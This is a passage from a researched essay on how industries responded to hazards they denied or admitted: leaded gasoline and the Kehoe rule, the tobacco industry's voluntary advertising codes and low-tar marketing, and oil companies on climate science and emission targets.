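On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the companies together with doctors, health officials and labour representatives in Washington. He had no legal power to restrict leaded gasoline. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would make the world's oil go further.

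Several critics accepted that strict discipline could make the factories reasonably safe, but they worried more about exhaust and garages. Alice Hamilton, an authority on industrial poisons at Harvard, asked how anyone would control the whole country. Her colleague Joseph Aub calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed. The dispute also divided experts outside the industry. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, reported that interviews with 170 people who had handled the fuel or the additive in Detroit had found no illness caused by it. He thought the evidence did not justify a ban.

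Some experts who helped Ethyl were less confident in private. Rosner and Markowitz found a confidential letter in which Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for the company, told a government official he was "convinced that there is some hazard". Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned journal editorial vouching for the fuel's safety while consulting for Ethyl. The letters show that some insiders had doubts, but not that the companies knew exhaust was harming the public.

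The companies were more clearly misleading about alternatives. Midgley said in 1925 that no other available material could do the job, although he had described alcohol and benzene as remedies for knock in 1922. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote privately that blends containing benzol, a form of benzene, worked at least as well as leaded gasoline. Benzol was also poisonous, as Howard had pointed out at the conference, and alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. But a company that tells the public it has no alternative makes a danger seem more acceptable, even if it believes the danger is small.

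The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts, and the Public Health Service examined 252 people for the committee. Of these, 134 drove cars that ran on leaded gasoline or worked in garages that used it. The others were drivers and garage workers who used ordinary gasoline, and men from two factories with heavy lead dust. The doctors found some damaged red blood cells but no clear cases of lead poisoning among those exposed to leaded gasoline.

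In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline, as long as its composition stayed as specified and proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. But it warned that it had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It asked Congress to fund the Surgeon General's continued investigation.

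The study's small size supports the committee's caution. If the fuel had been poisoning 1 per cent of exposed workers, a study of 134 people would still have had a 26 per cent chance of finding no cases. A labour organiser at the conference counted more than 760,000 drivers, garage labourers and filling-station workers in the country, so a 1 per cent rate would have meant about 7,600 cases. The study also provided little evidence about children or about harm that takes decades to appear. The government never carried out the further studies. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for them instead, and sales resumed in 1926.

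### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's answer

Kehoe told the conference that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop distributing leaded gasoline "from that moment". He added that nobody should discard such a useful material because of mere opinions. The historian Alan Loeb later named this position the Kehoe rule. It allowed sales to continue until critics proved harm, while Aub and others wanted the companies to prove safety first.

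How well such a rule protects the public depends on who looks for the harm. For about forty years, the companies paid for most of the evidence they had promised to follow. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes how the lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on the subject.

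Kehoe argued that lead was naturally present in the body. Early in his research, in 1925, he tested men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline, and found that they excreted lead too. Other scientists suspected a mistake or hidden exposure, and Aub had found no lead in the bones of 19 of 26 amputees. But Kehoe came to believe that people had always taken in lead from food and water, that the body normally excreted as much as it absorbed, and that lead was harmless below a threshold. By 1959 he was reporting an average of just under 0.03 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood in healthy Americans and putting the danger level at 0.08, which seemed to leave a wide margin.

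Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. After learning to keep it out, he realised that other researchers had mistaken this contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the natural concentration in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre and the concentration in cities at more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as high.

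This undermined Kehoe's comparison. The people he called normal were heavily exposed, so finding lead in all of them did not show that such amounts were natural or harmless. Patterson had measured only contamination, and better evidence of harm came in the 1970s, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren. Kovarik reports that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, after the researchers allowed for social class and other differences.

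Kehoe probably believed what he said. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could refute the argument. Someone hiding what he knew would have had good reason to keep the paper out of print. Kehoe's sincerity does not show what Ethyl's directors thought, and it did not make the arrangement much safer, since an honest researcher can also defend a mistaken theory for decades if nobody else has the money to test it.

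### What the factory rules achieved

In 1926 the Public Health Service drafted rules for making and handling the additive. Manufacturers had to instruct workers about the danger, ventilate buildings, inspect equipment daily and fill containers through closed systems. Doctors had to test workers' blood and remove anyone who showed signs of absorbing lead. Only trained staff at large distribution centres could mix the additive into gasoline. Ethyl had already recalled the small cans of concentrate that filling-station attendants had been pouring into customers' tanks.

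Ethyl's president promised to follow the rules, and no state adopted them as law. His promise seems to have removed the pressure on states to do so. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) states that the service knew of no clinical lead poisoning in manufacturing, blending or mixing since then. An official who visited three plants in 1958 found very high standards. But without state laws, the companies did not have to report cases, so the government may not have heard of all of them.

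The rules did not cover workers who cleaned storage tanks that had held leaded gasoline. The first complaints of illness came in 1928. By 1940 Kehoe had counted 80 well-documented poisonings and about 15 deaths. Precautions existed, but workers did not always follow them. Ethyl then sent its own staff to supervise every tank cleaning in the country, and poisonings almost stopped.

Ethyl never denied that concentrated lead could kill, yet it took about twelve years to get this problem under control. After Bayway, when newspapers and governments were watching, the industry stopped sales within seven months. Admitting the hazard made it easier to agree on a remedy, but publicity seems to have determined how fast the companies acted. Checking also mattered a great deal, since the tank cleaners were not protected until supervision was added to their instructions.

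The factory hazard was easier to control for other reasons too. Ethyl was the only seller of the additive until the 1940s, so it had no competitor that could save money by ignoring the rules. When DuPont entered the market, it also promised to follow them. Closed equipment let the companies keep selling the additive, whereas the surest way to keep lead out of exhaust was to stop putting it in gasoline. The factory programme cost money and greatly reduced poisoning, but it had little independent inspection and no legal penalties. Because one company ran most of it, it also resembled a firm's internal safety programme more than an industry code.

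### The limit on lead per gallon

The 1926 rules also limited the additive to about 3 cubic centimetres (cc) per gallon of gasoline. Companies kept to this limit, and when the federal Bureau of Standards tested commercial gasoline in 1953, it found no sample above 3 cc. If the limit held back sales, it would be an example of companies restraining a hazard they publicly denied.

But the limit had restricted them very little. According to the U.S. Public Health Service, the committee had chosen it to match commercial practice at the time, not for health reasons. The average gallon contained about 0.6 cc in the mid-1930s and about 2 cc in the late 1950s. These averages include gasoline with little or no lead, so the limit may have affected some brands. DuPont estimated that premium gasoline contained about 2.5 cc in 1958, and new engines were creating demand for stronger fuel.

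That November Ethyl asked the Surgeon General to accept a new limit of 4 cc. He had no authority to forbid it, so the company seems to have valued official approval, which had helped to reassure the public since 1926. He appointed another committee, which met for two days in January 1959. The committee regretted that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926 and said it could not give a conclusive answer without better medical data. It also noted that some authorities thought Americans were already absorbing close to the tolerable limit of lead.

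The committee nevertheless found no sign that the increase would significantly raise the danger to the public. It asked the industry to raise the national average by no more than 0.25 cc a year and to keep it at or below 3.2 cc after five years. Ethyl forecast that under the higher limit the average would rise by a little over 0.2 cc a year, to 3.07 cc in 1963, so the conditions allowed everything the company expected to sell.

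The limit on additive per gallon also did not restrict how many gallons were sold. Annual American use of the additive rose from less than a million pounds in 1924 to about 500 million in 1956. By the early 1970s, at least 200,000 tons of lead went into American gasoline each year, four times the amount that had worried Aub. Yet the average gallon in 1973 held 2.2 grams of lead, or about 2.1 cc of the additive, still below the original limit. The companies had accepted a rule without admitting the danger, but the rule required almost no sacrifice and did not reduce the hazard.

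### The phase-down

Car makers began to abandon lead mainly because it ruined catalytic converters, rather than because it harmed people's health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less of several other pollutants, and GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, favoured using the converters to meet that requirement. From the mid-1970s, most new cars therefore needed unleaded gasoline.

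The same law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all their gasoline in stages. Ethyl, DuPont, other manufacturers and a refiners' association sued. In January 1975 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the order and set a legal standard close to Kehoe's rule. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they required the EPA to show that lead from cars measurably increased the lead in people's bodies and that this increase caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

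The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the order in March 1976. The majority in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) held that the words "will endanger" allowed the agency to act as a precaution, without first proving actual harm. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) describes a deeply divided court and a close vote. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, so manufacturers had to accept the restrictions even if they still disputed the danger.

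By 1986 the EPA had cut the permitted average to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon. According to Kovarik, the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans, so gasoline cannot account for the whole decline, but blood lead levels also fell in other countries as they phased out leaded fuel.

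In 1986, Japan became the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, according to Our World in Data. The United States ended its sale for road vehicles in 1996 but still allowed it in aircraft and some other machines. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, used up its stocks in July 2021, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2021) announced the end of leaded road fuel worldwide the following month.

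## Cigarette makers' voluntary codes

On 4 January 1954, most of the large American cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a chapter in a 2008 National Cancer Institute review, puts its readership at more than 43 million. The companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not injurious. They promised to cooperate with public health officials and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund studies of smoking.

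Since 1950 researchers had been finding far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among comparable people without the disease, and in 1953 Ernest Wynder and his colleagues produced tumours in mice using condensed cigarette smoke. In response, cigarette company executives met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton that December. According to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), they agreed to deny the harm, attack the research that showed it and pay for other research intended to divert attention from cigarettes, a strategy the industry followed for decades. Robert Kehoe had used scientific uncertainty in a similar way to defend leaded gasoline since 1925.

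In early 1954 a tobacco executive could still have sincerely doubted the evidence. Calfee points out in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* that the American Cancer Society, which sponsored some of the research, said that year only that the evidence justified suspicion. But sincere doubt soon became harder to sustain. That June the society announced that heavy smokers in a study of 180,000 men were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers. By 1959 the Surgeon General was calling smoking the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer.

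Lawsuits later exposed what the companies' own scientists had thought. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three British industry scientists toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused the disease. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, described the evidence against cigarettes as overwhelming and the evidence on the other side as scant.

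Judge Gladys Kessler compared cigarette companies' internal documents with their public statements in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), a civil racketeering case in federal district court in Washington. She found that the companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking and sold cigarettes "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court largely upheld her decision in 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling*.

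Some executives may have believed their own denials for a time. When a committee led by the Surgeon General concluded in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, the president of Lorillard said he could not believe it, according to *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the industry's advertising code. He had good reason to appear surprised even if he was not. The chemists' memos show that Reynolds, at least, had the information it needed before it signed any code.

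### The Cigarette Advertising Code

A week after the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed requiring a strong health warning on every cigarette pack and in every advertisement. At hearings in March, the companies challenged the FTC's authority and said they had been working on their own code. Nine of them announced the Cigarette Advertising Code about six weeks later. TIME called the code "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls.

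The code banned advertising in student publications, in comics and on programmes aimed mainly at people under 21. Companies could no longer give free samples to anyone under 21 or hand them out on campuses. Models had to be at least 25 and look it, and athletes could not appear as smokers. No advertisement could suggest that smoking was essential to social prominence, success or sexual attraction. A company could make a health claim only if the code's administrator was satisfied that the claim mattered to health and rested on valid data, or if he thought a disclaimer was appropriate and the company added one.

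On paper, the administrator was more independent of his industry than INPO's board of nuclear executives. He was not allowed to have a financial interest in a tobacco company. Advertisements needed his approval before they ran, and he could fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation and publicize it. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey.

The code contained no health warning. Senator Maurine Neuberger, one of the industry's main critics in Congress, granted that it would eliminate "certain gross practices" but said it ignored the crucial requirement. A company could justify dropping football players from its advertisements by saying that smoking was for adults, but it could hardly print a health warning while denying that smoking was dangerous. The companies' public position therefore allowed them to write a code, but not to include the one measure that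 would have told smokers about the danger.

*Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, explains that competition law there allowed companies to restrict advertising jointly only if they clearly aimed to limit harm to the public, which implied accepting that smoking was risky. In 1965–66 the cigarette companies proposed to curtail advertising that appealed to the young. The Federal Cartel Office objected that they did not plan to cut total advertising spending, and that an agreement that left their profits intact had no relevance to health.

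The FTC did not think the American code was enough either, and in June 1964 it ordered warnings on packs and in advertisements. The industry's supporters in Congress then argued that the code deserved a chance. In 1965 Congress required a cautious warning on packs but barred the FTC until mid-1969 from requiring one in advertisements, the rule the companies feared most. The code was only one of the industry's arguments, and the industry already had powerful allies from tobacco-growing states.

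### What the administrator approved

Pontius compared advertisements from before and after Meyner began enforcing the code in January 1965. One Camel commercial had shown men flying through a hurricane and then lighting up while the announcer described the danger. The approved version kept the same pictures, but the announcer described the flight as routine work. Advertising staff estimated that recording the new words cost about $400. Newport's jingle changed from "smokes fresher" to "tastes fresher". Meyner had said that he would judge the total impression of an advertisement, but he seems to have edited phrases instead.

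Under the code, athletes stopped endorsing cigarettes, models looked older and companies dropped the crudest health claims for filters. But Meyner did not check the audiences of the programmes that cigarette makers sponsored, and relied on the companies to judge whether a programme appealed to people under 21. Most of the companies had agreed to an earlier voluntary rule in 1963 against sponsoring programmes for the young, yet children and adolescents still made up 26 per cent of the audience for the network programmes they bought. This was probably less than their share of the population, but advertising to a general audience still reaches many children.

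In *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, published in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 1996, Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed three decades of advertising and concluded that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions "in the spirit and the letter". The industry had quietly dismantled the code's enforcement system soon after adopting the code, and left it out when it revised the code in 1990. The revision also banned companies from paying to place cigarettes in films, but internal documents show that they kept pursuing such deals for at least three more years.

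Other researchers asked more than 500 people to guess the ages of models in cigarette advertisements, and 91 per cent thought one Winston model was under 25. The model may have been older, but the code also covered how old models looked.

By the four-part test, the code was symbolic in most respects. Members gave up campus promotions and some successful campaigns, but Pontius thought the expense minor beside brand budgets of $1 million to $10 million a year. An outsider checked advertisements at first. The maximum charge of $100,000 was large enough to matter to a single brand, but a company could escape it by resigning. Lorillard resigned in 1966, and American Tobacco had left by 1967. The code did not measurably reduce the hazard. Consumption per adult fluctuated until the early 1970s instead of falling steadily, and the code did not require companies to change the cigarette itself.

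An independent administrator with formal penalties was therefore not enough, because a cigarette maker could leave the code and go on selling cigarettes. INPO, by contrast, had a regulator and an insurer behind it.

### Competing on tar

Although the companies jointly denied that cigarettes were dangerous, their advertisements frightened smokers by implying that rival brands were. In 1952 Lorillard, which had 6 per cent of the market, introduced Kent with a filter that it advertised as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Philip Morris said its cigarettes took "the fear out of smoking".

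The economist John Calfee, who worked at the FTC, thought this competition did more for smokers than the regulation that ended it. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, argues that frightening advertisements could increase a small company's sales even when they hurt the industry. Suppose a campaign shrinks the whole market by 3 per cent but wins the advertiser sales worth 1 per cent of it. A company with 6 per cent of the market loses sales worth 0.18 per cent of the market and gains 1 per cent. A company with 35 per cent loses 1.05 per cent and gains 1 per cent, so it would prefer that nobody ran such campaigns. In practice, the four smaller companies used fear in their advertising and the two largest, Reynolds and American Tobacco, did not.

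Cigarette sales per person fell by 3 per cent in 1953 and another 6 per cent in 1954. Calfee attributes part of the fall to advertising about health, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the heavy newspaper coverage of cancer research in the same months. The FTC then issued guidelines that ruled out most health claims. Companies began advertising low tar and nicotine instead, and average levels of both in the cigarettes they sold fell by more than a third between 1957 and 1960. In 1960 the FTC persuaded them to stop advertising tar altogether, and the decline slowed. In Calfee's view, the FTC's restrictions served the large companies, which could not have kept health out of advertising by private agreement because small firms would have been tempted to break it.

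The later history of the advertising code gives his argument some support. In March 1966 the FTC reversed its policy and said companies could advertise factual tar figures. Meyner would not accept the change, and within days Lorillard resigned from the code and prepared to advertise its tar figures. For a time, the voluntary code kept its members from advertising information that the government wanted smokers to have.

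But the argument assumes that low-tar cigarettes were safer. Lorillard used asbestos, which causes cancer, in Kent's first filter until 1956. The tar figures of the late 1950s were also less useful than Calfee suggests. *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by Peeler, an FTC official, describes them as inconsistent and impossible to compare, because companies had no standard test.

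The FTC began testing cigarettes on smoking machines in 1967. Manufacturers could lower a cigarette's tar rating by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. They also took deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to, so a cigarette with half the rated tar might deliver nearly as much tar as the one it replaced. Companies acknowledged in internal documents that the tests were inaccurate.

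For some years health officials also thought that lower tar might be reducing deaths from lung cancer. The National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found no convincing sign that the changes in cigarettes had benefited public health. Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had falsely marketed low-tar brands as less harmful and had given smokers an excuse for not quitting. Calfee wrote before most of the internal documents became public. His account of why small companies broke with the rest of the industry still seems right, but they were competing largely on tar levels measured by machine.

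In 1970 the FTC proposed to make cigarette companies print their tar ratings in advertisements. Eight companies promptly agreed to do so voluntarily, and the FTC shelved its rule. The ratings did not show how much tar smokers would inhale, but by the usual standards the agreement was good self-regulation. The companies kept to it for decades and reported each other, and a government laboratory supplied the figures until 1987. When Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand as having 1 milligram of tar, competitors complained that smokers' lips crushed the channels in the filter, and the FTC withdrew the rating and estimated 3 to 7 milligrams instead.

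### Leaving radio and television

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris and chairman of the industry's Tobacco Institute, told the Senate that cigarette makers were willing to stop advertising on radio and television. The industry still publicly disputed that smoking caused disease, but the offer looks like a serious restraint because broadcasting was its most prominent form of advertising.

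The cigarette makers had other reasons to offer to stop advertising on television and radio. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, had proposed a ban on cigarette commercials in February. Since 1967 it had also required stations that carried the commercials to give time to anti-smoking messages, which ran beside some of the most expensive advertising in the country. Established companies spent much of their advertising money taking customers from each other, so they could all save money by stopping together. According to Mother Jones, Cullman saw another advantage in that new competitors would find it prohibitively expensive to introduce a brand without television.

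The cigarette companies wanted protection from antitrust law before they jointly stopped broadcast advertising. Congress went further and banned it from 2 January 1971. Broadcasters, who had not offered to give up the advertising, expected to lose about $220 million a year. Within a year, cigarette makers doubled their spending on magazine advertisements and more than quadrupled it on newspaper advertisements. Anti-smoking messages largely disappeared from television, and cigarette consumption rose at first.

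The cigarette companies jointly agreed to a large sacrifice without admitting that smoking was dangerous, but it may have cost them very little. The episode suggests that rivals who deny a hazard can still agree to limits when those limits also suit them commercially. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept limits that reduced their sales.

### After the companies broke ranks

In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, with about 2 per cent of the market, settled lawsuits brought by 22 states. It admitted that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases and that nicotine is addictive, and it agreed to say on its packs that smoking is addictive. It also promised to hand over internal documents and help the states sue its competitors. Liggett was financially weak and could not have survived a large defeat in court, so the admission was one of the concessions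 it made to stay in business.

The larger companies settled with 46 states in November 1998. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, they agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards, cartoon characters, branded merchandise and paid placement in films. They also had to close the Tobacco Institute and the research committee's successor. The marketing restrictions partly overlapped with the old code, but state attorneys general could now take a company to court for breaking them.

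Philip Morris changed its public position only after this. In 1999 it acknowledged on its website the scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, and the next year it said it agreed. It also began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill that Philip Morris backed. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because tighter limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to catch up with the leading one. The same commercial reasoning had applied to limits on television advertising thirty years earlier.

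For a few years, rival companies took different positions on the same hazard under the same settlement. In 1999, the first full year of the settlement, companies spent $67.4 million advertising brands popular with teenagers in magazines with many young readers, an increase of 15 per cent. Philip Morris stopped advertising in dozens of these magazines in 2000, after public criticism. Reynolds continued, and in 2002 a Californian judge ordered it to pay $20 million, finding that it had made "absolutely no changes to its advertising campaigns" since the settlement. We would expect this contrast if acknowledgment made a company more careful, but Philip Morris also had the biggest brand and the most to lose from new lawsuits. It also acted alone, so its decision was not industry self-regulation.

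Philip Morris's acknowledgment of the hazard seems to have made little difference when it joined other companies in writing a code. In 2001 it announced international marketing standards with British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement of Matthew L. Myers* (2001) called them "pathetically weak", and the group said that many countries already had stricter laws. A campaign group could be expected to dislike any industry code, but industry documents from Lebanon also suggest that companies offered such codes to avoid legal restrictions. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a plan from about 2000, when officials there were discussing an advertising ban. The companies would list concessions they could make voluntarily and hope to "put the matter to bed" for many years.

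Philip Morris's dispute with the government continued after the company accepted the science. Kessler's 2006 ruling covered Philip Morris as well as companies that had admitted less, and she ordered them to publish statements correcting what they had told the public. The companies argued over the wording and placement for more than a decade. The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017, and in shops from 2023 until mid-2025. Kessler imposed no such order on Liggett, which she found had abandoned the scheme.

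Congress gave the FDA power over cigarettes in 2009 and banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" from packs and advertisements unless the agency approved them. In January 2025 the FDA proposed to cut nicotine in cigarettes to a level that would not sustain addiction, and days later the new Trump administration withdrew a separate plan to ban menthol cigarettes. The major manufacturers opposed both measures, although they no longer denied that nicotine is addictive.

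More than 40 per cent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, compared with about 11 per cent in 2023. The Surgeon General's 2014 history attributes the decline by then to taxes, federal laws, restrictions on advertising, public reports on the health risks, nicotine medications and the 1998 settlement. In 2026 the main limits on how American companies sell cigarettes are still ones that legislatures and courts can enforce.

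## Oil and gas companies on climate change and on drilling accidents

Like the cigarette makers, Exxon publicly questioned a danger that its own scientists had described to its managers. It and other oil companies spent years doubting that their products were warming the planet, but they never denied that a well could blow out and kill its crew. The American Petroleum Institute (API), their main trade association in the United States, wrote drilling standards and lobbied on climate policy. If firms control the dangers they admit, we would expect them to have policed drilling well. The industry also split over climate science in the late 1990s, so we can ask whether the companies that accepted the science went on to do more about climate change than those that didn't.

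### What Exxon's scientists projected

Historians had already shown that Exxon accepted human-caused warming in its internal documents. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's projections were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of these with their own models, usually together with academics, and had passed on the other four from outside researchers.

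The researchers compared each projection with actual temperatures up to 2019. A projection passed if the gap between projected and actual warming was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 per cent. When the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases, 12 passed. Their highest figure, 83 per cent, comes from counting all the scenarios in one graph as a single projection.

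A vague projection passes this test more easily than a precise one, so the researchers also calculated a skill score. A score of 100 per cent means a perfect match, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. Projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections.

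The scientists' margin of error excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming, and they expected the warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. These estimates are better evidence of what managers believed than the eventual accuracy of the projections, which nobody could have known in 1982.

Supran and colleagues contrast this research with the company's public statements. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that people did not yet understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. ExxonMobil has replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and it did publish some of the research in scientific journals. Two of the three researchers who made the comparison have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, though anyone can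 check their figures against the documents. Raymond may have trusted the company's scientists less than Supran and his colleagues do, but he had no research from them that supported what he told the public.

Other companies had access to similar information. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that API ran a task force on climate science from 1979 to 1983, with senior scientists and engineers from nearly every major oil company.

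### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies that opposed limits on emissions worked together through the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers set up in June 1989. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, found that it grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15 per cent of its members, fewer than the electric utilities, but the American Petroleum Institute (API) represented all the major oil companies. According to the Climate Investigations Center, Shell, Texaco and Amoco were among the founders.

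The coalition told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would hurt the economy and that developing countries would have to act too. These were mostly reasons to wait, whereas cigarette makers had offered Congress a code when they asked it to hold off. The coalition wanted any measures to be voluntary. In October 1993 the Clinton administration published a climate plan that relied entirely on voluntary efforts, and the coalition claimed a "pivotal role" in this.

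According to Brulle, the coalition's own scientists told it in December 1995 that the main arguments of climate sceptics were false. That month the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The coalition joined an unsuccessful public attack on the relevant chapter's lead author. BP left the coalition in October 1996.

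Seven months later BP's chief executive explained the company's position at Stanford University. Browne (1997), in *Climate Change Speech*, argued that the time to consider policy was "when the possibility cannot be discounted" that greenhouse gases and climate change are linked, rather than when the link had been conclusively proved. This was close to the opposite of Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline, which let sales continue until critics proved harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quoted an industry figure as saying "He's out of the church," even though Browne still thought drastic restrictions on fossil fuels would be wrong and said solar power would add to oil and gas, not replace them.

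Shell also left the Global Climate Coalition in April 1998. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, required developed countries to cut their emissions. Shell supported its targets, and the coalition rejected them. *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1998) quotes Shell's chairman, Mark Moody-Stuart, calling the differences "irreconcilable". Most of the other big oil and car companies left over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners.

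Some companies may have left the coalition because it had already won. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, as the Kyoto Protocol later did. Brulle quotes a coalition official who said that many American firms then thought the treaty would never be ratified and turned their attention elsewhere. The coalition disbanded in January 2002, after President Bush rejected Kyoto.

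After leaving the coalition, Shell still belonged to other lobbies that opposed climate rules. *Shell Quits Trade Group Over Climate-Change Positions* (Mufson, 2019) reported that Shell was leaving the American refiners' association but staying in API, despite "some misalignment" with API's views. Shell accepted the science but continued to help fund API, which often lobbied against regulation based on it.

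### What BP did next

In 1998 BP promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations to 10 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010. It gave its business units emission allowances that they could trade with each other. Shell set a similar target of a 10 per cent cut by 2002, according to Burke's *Global Climate Change as a Business Differentiator* (2001). Environmental Finance reported that BP required its units to take part in its internal trading scheme, while Shell's scheme was voluntary.

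BP met its target about eight years early. BP's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016) gives the company's emissions as 90 million tonnes in 1990, 95 million in 1998 and 81 million in 2001, which was 15 per cent below 1998. ACHR News' *Energy company cuts greenhouse gas emissions by 9 million tons* (2002) reports that Browne said the cut had no net cost.

Trading probably contributed less than its admirers thought. *BP's emissions trading system*, a Stanford study based on interviews with the company's managers, found that no money changed hands when business units traded. The scheme worked mainly by drawing managers' attention to savings they had overlooked, such as gas they were burning off or releasing but could have sold. A company that doubted climate science would also have had reason to make those savings, although BP found them because it had started looking.

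The law may also have helped. Browne said BP had cut flaring (burning off unwanted gas) in Norway to less than a fifth of its 1991 level through simple, inexpensive measures. Norway had taxed carbon dioxide from offshore platforms since 1991, so BP had more reason to look for such measures there than in most countries.

BP's target also left out most of the emissions connected with its business. By Browne's figures, the company's operations produced about 9 million tonnes of carbon in 1997. The fuel its customers burned brought the total to around 95 million. A 10 per cent cut in emissions from operations would therefore have removed about 1 per cent of the total. In 2002 BP was planning to raise oil and gas production by 5.5 per cent a year. If emissions from its products had grown at that rate from their 1997 level, one year's growth would have added about 4.7 million tonnes, five times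 what the cut had saved.

BP then promised to hold its operational emissions at their 2001 level, and retired that target in 2008. Its emissions had fallen to 61.8 million tonnes by 2012, but by then it was selling oilfields and other assets to pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill. When a company sells an oilfield, the emissions move to the buyer's accounts. BP's plans for a later target also involved asset sales. In a 2019 internal paper, BP forecast that its emissions that year could be 0.3 million tonnes above their 2015 level, depending on the sale of some of its American onshore business.

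### Voluntary programmes and methane

The voluntary programmes that the coalition had favoured in the 1990s produced little measurable benefit. The best evaluations concern electric utilities, which were among the coalition's main members. In a study published in 2011, Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon examined a federal registry in which companies could report their own emissions reductions. They found that participating utilities had increased their overall emissions while reporting reductions, and that utilities outside the registry had reduced theirs. The rules allowed companies to report individual projects, so a utility that cut 100,000 tonnes at one plant and added 300,000 at another could truthfully report a reduction of 100,000.

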